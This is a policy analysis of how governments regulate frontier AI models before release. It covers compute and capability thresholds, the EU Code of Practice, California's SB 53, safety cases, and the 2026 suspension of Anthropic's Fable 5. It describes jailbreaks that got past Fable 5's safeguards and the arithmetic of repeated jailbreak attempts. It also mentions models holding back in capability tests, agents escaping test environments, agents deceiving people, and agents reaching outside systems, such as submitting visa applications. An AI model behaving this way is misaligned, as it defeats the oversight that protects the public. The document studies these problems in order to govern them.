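A model can also perform better after training if its user pays for more computation while it works on a problem, as the UK AI Security Institute found in its hacking tests. A threshold for training compute doesn't measure this improvement. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses these thresholds as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because early rules relied on the compute used in pre-training before reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use became more important.

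Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can produce a capable model whose compute count is well below the threshold. Suppose a developer uses the 49-billion-parameter model to generate 10 trillion tokens of text and trains a 10-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 6 × 10^23 operations, and generating the text takes roughly another 10^24, at about two operations per active parameter per token. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer counts both amounts if the text isn't public, but need not count the training of the larger model. The total is about 1.6 × 10^24, less than a sixth of the EU threshold, although the small model may have much of the larger one's skill.

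These rules also exclude narrow models, because they cover only general-purpose ones. The guidelines give the example of a weather model trained with 10^24 operations, which is not general-purpose because it can do only one kind of thing. The same reasoning would presumably exclude a model that can only design genetic sequences, even if it would help someone make a virus. SB 53 likewise covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use.

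A compute threshold also covers models that need little attention. In 2025, Erben and colleagues thought that a threshold of 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They recommended 10^26, and suggested using compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That seems the right use for it. Crossing the threshold is a good reason for officials to examine a model, but it is weak evidence of what they will find, and a model below the threshold may still be dangerous.

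### Revenue and cost

SB 53's heavier duties apply only to a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Officials can check revenue from company accounts, and including affiliates prevents a large company from avoiding the duties by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary.

Revenue shows what a company can afford, but not what its model can do. A new laboratory with billions from investors but few customers would fall below the $500 million threshold, and one that gives away its model's weights might too. Because the law uses the previous year's revenue, a company that grows past $500 million in February wouldn't face the heavier duties until the following January.

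The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The text that its sponsor, Ted Lieu, published in July covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, which the Secretary of Homeland Security would determine. A company with its own data centre therefore could not avoid the requirement by showing that it paid less.

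A cost threshold is a compute threshold that moves with prices. Assume, for illustration, that an hour on one H100 chip costs $2. With the Commission's assumption about speed, 10^25 operations would then cost about $11 million and 10^26 about $112 million, so the bill's $100 million threshold would be close to California's. If the price halved, $100 million would buy twice as many operations, and the compute threshold would double automatically. This helps the rule keep up with the largest models, but cheaper chips do not make a hazardous ability safer.

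The bill's second test fits unreleased models badly. The bill covers a company only if it offers "such technology" to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model has no customers and no revenue. If "such technology" means the particular system, the bill would not cover any model until well after its release. If it means all of a company's large systems, the bill could cover an established developer's unreleased model but not a newcomer's. In *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Broadband Breakfast asked whether the bill would reach an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test of an unreleased model. This is more doubtful because the bill excludes incidents within structured testing. In late November the bill was still in committee.

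### A secret test of ability

Executive Order 14409 covers models based on their measured hacking abilities rather than a proxy. The White House gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of these abilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The published order does not give a figure for the threshold.

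This trigger can find models that a compute threshold would miss, such as a small distilled model or a specialised hacking model, and it can leave out a huge model that is poor at hacking. But the benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so it would not select a model whose one dangerous skill was biology. Like any test, it may also fail to designate a model that underperforms because the testers lack skill or because the model is holding back. The order lets developers ask about models still under development, which allows earlier testing, but further training can make the answer out of date before release.

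There are good reasons to keep the test secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model on them, making the score meaningless, or adjust the model to score just below the threshold. Attackers could learn from a published test which skills the NSA considers decisive. Brundage and colleagues, who generally want more outside scrutiny, accept that publishing some information about assessments could damage later ones.

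The drawback is that nobody outside the government can check the threshold or how officials apply it. A developer can calculate its training compute before buying any chips, but it has to ask whether the order covers its model, and the order says only that agencies will share assessments "as appropriate". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation to catch errors. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, but they all work for the same government and the order gives none of them a veto.

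The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. They already work for the agencies that run the benchmark, so they could start quickly, but this also makes them less independent of those agencies.

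Some of the secrecy also seems unnecessary. The UK AI Security Institute publishes models' scores on hacking tests and describes the kinds of task involved without revealing the solutions. The NSA could describe the level of ability it considers dangerous, and say how many models it has tested and designated, while keeping the tasks classified. As long as the scheme is voluntary, a wrong designation does a developer fairly little harm. If Congress attached binding duties to the same threshold, companies would have to obey a standard they could not read, and the Federation's objection would be much stronger.

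### Changing the threshold

Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date. According to Erben and colleagues, the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would offset only about a year and a half of growth.

It isn't obvious whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But society may learn to defend itself against an ability that was once dangerous, and a regulator can examine only so many models, which are reasons to raise it. The choice depends on whether the rule is meant to detect new abilities in the most advanced models or to cover every model that has a given ability.

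The Commission can change the EU threshold by a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a new legislative process. It can also add benchmarks and revise the criteria for designating models. But the consolidated law of 27 July 2026 still had the original threshold of 10^25. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, and that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. An internal note listed a threshold review among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were about to pass 10^25 and that the Commission had still not committed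 to an update.

As written, California's procedure is slower. The Department of Technology must send the Legislature annual recommendations, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can change the definitions. The department must consider thresholds used elsewhere and align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions of the system and the company by rule within 90 days, and then annually. The Secretary could use this power to settle whether the bill covers unreleased models.

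The federal agencies can revise their classified threshold at any time without telling the public. This is the fastest of the four procedures and the hardest to scrutinise. If the NSA designated fewer models next year, outsiders could not tell whether the models had become less dangerous or the agency had raised the threshold.

A threshold could also adjust automatically. Erben and colleagues suggest setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, though this depends on developers disclosing their largest runs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Brundage and colleagues point out that very few models might meet a time-based definition like this if progress slowed, even though the models that no longer qualified would be just as capable as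 before.

Brundage and colleagues suggest using several triggers, any one of which would be enough, with one for general ability and others for dangers in specific fields such as biology. Knowledgeable officials could then quickly exempt models that do not need scrutiny. Compute would work well as the earliest trigger, because the regulator could use it to identify large models in advance. The regulator would then use tests during and after training to decide how closely to examine each one. Small and narrow models would still need a trigger based on ability, because they would use too little compute to set off the first one.

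## What can a safety standard require of a system that does not exist yet?

A rule must specify what a developer has to do when its model meets the rule's trigger. Legislators usually decide this long before anyone has built the model, so they are writing an anticipatory standard. They can't know what future models will be able to do or which safeguards will work on them, but they can choose a kind of standard that requires less of this knowledge in advance.

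### Four kinds of standard

A legislature that wants to stop frontier models from helping with cyberattacks could prescribe a safeguard, set a performance target, require a process, or ask each developer for a safety case.

A law can prescribe a specific safeguard that every developer must use, such as training models with human feedback to refuse requests for attack code. An inspector can check this easily, but legislators have to know that the measure works and will keep working. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives required training with human feedback as an example of a specific rule. It also reports that developers had mostly relied on this technique to make models refuse harmful requests, but that recent research pointed to a better one, which changes how a model represents harmful behaviour internally. A legislature that had prescribed human feedback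 a year earlier might already have been requiring the weaker method.

A performance target sets the result and leaves the method to the developer. For example, a model might have to refuse 95% of harmful requests in a specified test. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% in OpenAI's own jailbreak test, so it would fail at 95% and pass at 90%. To choose between those figures, a regulator has to know how attackers behave. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10). A refusal rate of 99% would lower that chance to about 10%, and a rate of 99.9% would lower it to about 1%. Real attempts are not independent, and other filters may catch some of them, so this calculation can't determine the right target. The regulator also needs a test that predicts how models behave in real use and that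 developers cannot train their models to pass.

A standard can require a process in which the developer looks for ways its model could help attackers, tests for them, decides beforehand which results would be unacceptable, and acts on the results. The regulator has to know what competent risk management looks like, but it can write the requirement without knowing anything about the model. The drawback is that a developer can go through every step and do each one badly.

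A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that developers typically rely on: the model cannot do the dangerous thing (inability), safeguards would prevent harm even if it can (control), and the model is unlikely to attempt harm (alignment). OpenAI could not argue that Astra was incapable of cyberattacks, because the model had already produced a working attack in the company's own tests. The company would have to argue from control, and perhaps from alignment for attacks that no user requests.

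A legislature can require a safety case while knowing very little about future models, but the regulator then needs a great deal of expertise to evaluate it. An inability argument may look convincing and still be wrong because the testers were unskilled or the model performed below its ability. If the law instead prescribes a safeguard, legislators need the expertise when they write it, and inspectors need little later.

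### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues place safety requirements on a spectrum from principles to rules. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, and a limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule. Drivers know exactly how to comply with the limit, and the police can enforce it cheaply. But a rule can be wrong for the conditions, and people may follow its wording while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions tests. A principle adapts better to new circumstances, but it costs more to enforce and leaves people less sure whether they are complying.

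Their method for choosing starts with how specific a requirement should be. Policymakers should ask how well the risk is understood, whether it is clear what would reduce it, how much legal certainty companies need, and whether companies' interests match the public's. A mismatch of interests can be a reason to avoid either principles or rules, because a company may interpret a principle to suit itself or look for loopholes in a rule.

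Policymakers should ask whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body ought to write the details. The answer depends on who has the knowledge, who can revise the text most easily, and who has the right incentives. Statutes usually take longest to change, but standards bodies can also be slow when many members have to agree.

For frontier AI, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, such as requiring developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level. Regulators and outside experts should closely monitor how companies interpret these principles, and governments should urgently build the capacity for that oversight. Rules can follow as good practice becomes clear, though some could be set immediately, such as a list of the information that developers must report about a model.

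US nuclear regulation began with specific requirements for power plants. These were burdensome and had not prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, and from the 1990s the regulator relied more on principles. However, the first nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did, because the US military had developed the technology. AI regulators have no such advantage, which is one of the main reasons for them to start with principles instead.

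The argument rests on assumptions including that risks are changing fast, that developers know the most about safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions may reasonably prefer more rules.

The assumption about risk has held up well. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026, agents deceived people. The institute had not foreseen this, and a detailed rule written in 2024 would probably not have covered it either. The EU and California both regulate developers' processes and leave most technical choices to the developers, which is close to the first recommendation.

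Governments have been slower to provide the close oversight that was supposed to accompany the principles. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls until a year later. The delay gave developers time to work with the AI Office, but during that year they interpreted broad duties while the Commission had no power to correct them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that California still needed to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

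Policy organisations still disagree about how to balance principles and rules. The Tony Blair Institute favours a principles-based law for the UK, with competent authorities setting thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a rules-based approach to controlling deployment, including a clearly defined procedure for pausing or prohibiting a model in the most serious cases. A law could combine the two by using principles to govern how a developer makes its model safe and rules to govern how an authority may stop a release. Stopping a release calls for rules because a company that faces a ban needs to know what it is accused of and how to answer.

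### The EU procedure

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, by Samwald and colleagues, turns these broad duties into a procedure. It is voluntary, and developers may show compliance in other ways. Following it does not conclusively prove compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

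The procedure starts with a safety framework, in which the developer describes how it will assess and reduce risks. The developer must specify when in a model's life it will run lighter tests, for example after a certain amount of training compute. It must also state who is responsible for each risk and whether anyone outside the company, such as a government, has a say in the decision to go ahead. The developer must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office must receive an unredacted copy within five business days of that approval, so it may get the copy only a week before the model comes out.

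The framework must also define acceptable risk. For each of the four risks that the Code names, including cyberattacks, the developer must set measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The developer must also outline the safeguards it would need at each tier, so it has to write a standard for a model that does not exist yet.

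A tier for cyberattacks could resemble an outcome that Stelling and colleagues reproduce from Meta's framework, in which a model can break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help. Evaluators could test for that on a simulated network with active defenders. A tier defined as "severe cyber capability" would be much harder to test for.

After identifying and analysing the risks, the developer compares them with its criteria for acceptable risk. It must leave a safety margin for weak tests, for safeguards that attackers get round, and for improvements in the model after the assessment. If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before continuing. It may also have to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. These duties apply to development and use as well as to release, but the Code requires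 the full assessment only before the model goes on the market and after certain later changes. A model that only the developer's staff use may therefore get just the lighter tests.

The results go into a model report. Its core is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, together with the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This is very close to a safety case. The developer also has to supply:

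- the results of every relevant evaluation, and how testers tried to bring out the model's full abilities
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each of these evaluations, and more if the AI Office asks
- available reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none
- an outline of how it intends to develop the model over the next six months

The samples let an official read what the model did instead of relying on a score. If a model failed a hacking task because its software tools crashed, an official who saw only the score might conclude that the model was harmless, but the sample would show the crash.

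The Code requires developers to justify releasing a model but not to wait for anyone's approval. The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report that includes the justification and wait up to 15 business days for the rest, so officials may not see the evaluation results until three weeks after the model's release.

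After release, developers have to keep the report up to date. A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the justification, for instance by giving the model new tools, must repeat the assessment and update the report before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. The developer also has to review its framework at least once a year after release, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate.

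### The Californian procedure

SB 53 also starts with a framework, but large developers must publish theirs. The framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of internal use. The act does not set the thresholds or specify how strict they must be. Developers must review their frameworks every year, and if they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

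A large developer's report on a new model must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and to what extent outside evaluators took part. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use.

| | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the framework | The AI Office in full; the public gets a summary if managing the risks requires it | The public |
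| Report on a new model | To the AI Office by release, with up to 15 business days' grace for the full version | Published by release |
| Internal use | Part of the general risk assessment | Separate summaries for the state, normally every three months |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

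The Californian procedure gives the public more information, while the European one gives officials more evidence. A journalist or rival company can read a Californian framework and complain that the developer has broken it. In Europe, only the AI Office sees the sample outputs and the full justification, so the procedure relies heavily on the office's ability to assess them.

According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the lowest revenue at which these duties apply, the maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The largest developers earn many times more and would hardly notice a single fine, but they might care about a public finding that they had violated their own framework.

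### What "state of the art" requires

The Code requires frameworks, model evaluations and methods of risk modelling to be at least "state of the art". It defines this as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of such models accept as the best at the time. METR (2025), in an example framework based on the Code, interprets the requirement as a duty to meet and exceed best practice.

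Under this wording, a duty can become stricter without anyone amending the Code. Suppose a developer tests for hacking ability with short puzzles, the most advanced method when it signed. Researchers then build simulated networks with active defenders, which predict real attacks better, and other developers adopt them. The first developer now falls short, although its tests have not changed. Under a rule that named the puzzles, it would still comply until somebody rewrote the rule.

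Since the definition refers to research in general, a university laboratory could raise the standard even if every company preferred to leave it unchanged. Best practice, by contrast, depends on what the companies themselves accept, so it would decline if they all relaxed their methods together. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies' frameworks already measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

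A duty to keep up with the state of the art leaves developers less certain of what the law requires. The Code does not specify who decides that the state of the art has moved, or how long developers have to catch up. A developer may learn that it has moved only when the AI Office asks why it used an old method. Read literally, the duty can never be settled, because a method that everyone adopts becomes best practice, and the state of the art must then go beyond it. Developers can protect themselves a little by recording why they chose a method, which the Code requires if they rely on that method to show compliance.

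The Code uses the looser word "appropriate" for the safeguards and for the number of risk scenarios. A recital adds that appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. So the duty to test becomes stricter more clearly than the duty to protect does. This may be sensible, since the right safeguard depends on the model and how the developer releases it, but it leaves more room for argument about whether a safeguard is good enough.

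### How developers' frameworks score

Both procedures depend heavily on what companies write in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks that companies published after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups. One criterion is whether a company defines the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider".

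| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment of risks | Identification of risks | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
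| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The median overall score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot without devising new commitments.

These scores are low partly because the criteria, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, come from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company that promises much scores well even if it does little. Rankings also depend on the method. Meta scored 21% here but 5% from AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence about companies' safety practices. The paper discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.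 Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026.

Even so, the details show that, by Schuett and colleagues' test, governance is ready for rules but risk analysis is not. Combined, the best commitments on governance score 75%, while those on risk analysis and evaluation score only 39%. Companies therefore already have good models to copy for questions such as who may approve a release and who checks the decision, but nobody has worked out how to define acceptable risk precisely.

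The EU Code already draws roughly this line. It lists specific governance roles but leaves developers to choose their own risk tiers. A developer that fills all the roles, as appropriate for its risks, can presume that it has met the governance requirement. At larger companies, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. In an assessment of 12 companies, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit.

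### Companies that write their own test

However, a company can set a threshold its model won't reach, or change the threshold when the model gets too close. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. By then the company had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI also released the model without the usual evaluation report, although it had committed to sharing the results.

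Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this approach as "trust but verify". Because the companies have much of the expertise, lawmakers trust them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, but give public bodies the power to check their claims. Officials who wrote the thresholds alone would know less about the models and would probably set some thresholds too high or too low.

This is a good reason to let companies propose the test, but verification addresses only part of the objection. An auditor can confirm that a developer ran the tests it described and reported the results honestly, but the threshold may still be too lenient. The European Commission could reject such a threshold, because following the Code does not prove compliance with the AI Act. SB 53 gives officials less basis for rejecting it, because a developer that openly sets a lenient threshold and then observes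 it appears to comply.

Auditors are also limited in what they can check today. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. The lowest is the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to choose their own metrics instead of just confirming the company's results on metrics it chose, which would address the problem of lenient tests more directly.

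Making frameworks enforceable can also weaken them. If a state can fine a company for breaking its own promises, the company's lawyers have a reason to promise less. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues graded its older policy because it was more comprehensive. One company's documents are weak evidence, and the difference may have other causes. A legislature can counter the incentive to promise less by specifying the minimum that a framework must contain. The EU Code does this in more detail than SB 53, for example by requiring measurable tiers for cyberattacks.

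### A safety case before training

Most safety cases concern a model that can be tested. But a developer might also have to justify a training run before it starts, since the EU Code allows development to proceed only if the risks are acceptable.

An inability argument would be weak at this stage because the developer would have to forecast from earlier models that the new one will not be able to carry out a serious cyberattack. Such forecasts can be too low. In 2026, two models exceeded the UK institute's trend for hacking ability within months of its estimate. An alignment argument would be weaker still, because training can change how a model behaves.

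A control argument is more promising, because the computers, network connections and monitoring exist before the model does. A regulator could have experts try to break out of the training environment, check that someone is watching while agents work, and ask what result would make the developer stop. The incidents of July 2026 happened in tests, but they involved similar weaknesses. Agents could reach outside systems, and at the UK institute nobody was watching in real time. An inspector could have found both problems without knowing how capable the models were. The developer would still have to repeat the argument as training went on, because an environment that contains the current model may not contain a more capable one.

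## What can governments do today about a model that has not been released?

A safety standard has little effect unless a public authority can make developers meet it. As of early December 2026, few authorities have the legal power to do this before a model is released. The United States has no federal statute for this purpose. The European Union's powers apply mainly once a model is on the market. China checks AI services before their public launch, but mostly for unacceptable content. The United Kingdom tests models only if developers agree. In practice, governments sometimes go well beyond these arrangements. In June 2026, for example, a US Commerce Department order issued under export rules led Anthropic to withdraw a model from all its customers the same day.

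### American testing by agreement

The US government first gained access to unreleased models through agreements with individual companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, access to their major new models before and after public release. Those agreements did not cover every frontier developer, and they did not provide for telling the public about the tests. CAISI signed further testing agreements in May 2026. These agreements let officials examine a model but give them no power to stop its release.

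On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which officials can have access for up to 30 days to a model that meets the NSA's classified threshold, before its developer releases it to "trusted partners". The White House had abandoned a draft with a longer review window on 21 May.

The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a developer plans to give the model to a group of banks and utilities on 1 October, officials can have it from 1 September, and the public launch might follow in November. The government also has a say in who receives the model first. This may matter as much as the testing, because partners that run power grids or widely used software can repair flaws before attackers have the same model.

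The order's bar on using it to create mandatory licensing applies only to its section on frontier models. Elsewhere, the order preserves the authority federal departments have under other laws and creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A developer therefore can't rely on the order to stop a department that finds a licensing power in another statute. The Commerce Department claimed such a power ten days after the order.

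Agencies had until 1 August to produce the framework. A White House official said that they had met the deadline and that talks on next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In July, the Congressional Research Service had pointed out that such a scheme could miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks. It also noted that the order provided no new money and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers.

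### The suspension of Fable 5

In June, Anthropic released two related models: Mythos 5, a powerful system for cybersecurity work, and Fable 5, a version for the general public with safeguards meant to keep users away from the most dangerous hacking abilities. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, presumably because it could not quickly establish each user's nationality. Its other models stayed available.

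A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. By its account, the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic said the technique turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

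The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* describes a more serious flaw, which let researchers, reportedly at Amazon, get past Fable 5's safeguards to the abilities of Mythos 5 underneath. It also mentions a possible fear that a China-linked group would use the jailbreak, but treats this as unconfirmed because its sources are anonymous. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in calling the flaw minor. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate.

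In the weeks before launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks existed and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. The US government later acted on something that came to light after the release, so testing the model beforehand had not removed the need for a power to act later.

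The suspension lasted 18 days. In its last week, the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what the company had agreed to do in return:

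- detect and address security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The second commitment covers models that Anthropic has not released. But it came from a negotiation with Anthropic alone, so it does not bind OpenAI or Google.

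### Was the order lawful?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use an "is informed" letter to notify a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

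Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, so lawyers could check its legal basis. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found two provisions in it. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by parties from countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter contained no explanation of which of these uses the models would serve, or why a rule about a few countries should apply to a customer in Canada. The other, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

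It is less clear whether a user of Fable 5 receives an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But BIS has said that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. A Fable 5 user types a request and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or source code.

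The government's best reply is probably that a rival could distil the model by training its own on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of extracting abilities in this way. Giving users access would then resemble transferring the technology. Harvard Law Review counters that, for ordinary software, the regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from it to something like its source code, so it would be odd to treat distillation more strictly.

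Other laws seem no better suited to controlling an unreleased model. The president's emergency economic powers cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could instead add advanced models to its public list of controlled goods. The Biden administration created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

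Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left little time for a ruling. The government can therefore make the same claim again, and a developer deciding whether to obey would have to guess how a court would rule on it.

The government's case would be stronger in some ways for an unreleased model. The regulations exempt software that has been widely disseminated, and Anthropic could plausibly have claimed this exemption for Fable 5, but a developer could hardly claim it for a model that only its own staff have used. Harvard Law Review also accepts that access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. Frontier developers employ many foreign researchers, some of whom work directly with weights. A letter about those employees would have a stronger legal basis than one about customers,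 and could disrupt a model's development months before launch. It would still be a clumsy way to deal with a dangerous model, because export law concerns who receives a technology. A US citizen could still use the model for an attack, and the developer could keep training it.

### The accord and its auditors

The government took a gentler approach to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in June. Sobhan reports that OpenAI limited the model to vetted partners at the government's request and delayed the full public launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", but the company complied. The government had suspended Fable 5 two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that it might receive a similar letter if it refused.

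On 29 September, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Trump and executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. They also promised to try to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called these principles "morally binding". The accord appears to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

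Five days later, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee the technology, so its report is due in the first half of February 2027. Clayton wants a process for reporting incidents, and the Force is considering making it mandatory to report them, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He cited Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said. The Force told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems, but its published remit includes no power to punish a company that ignores it. Its members do have powers in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson,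 for example, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law.

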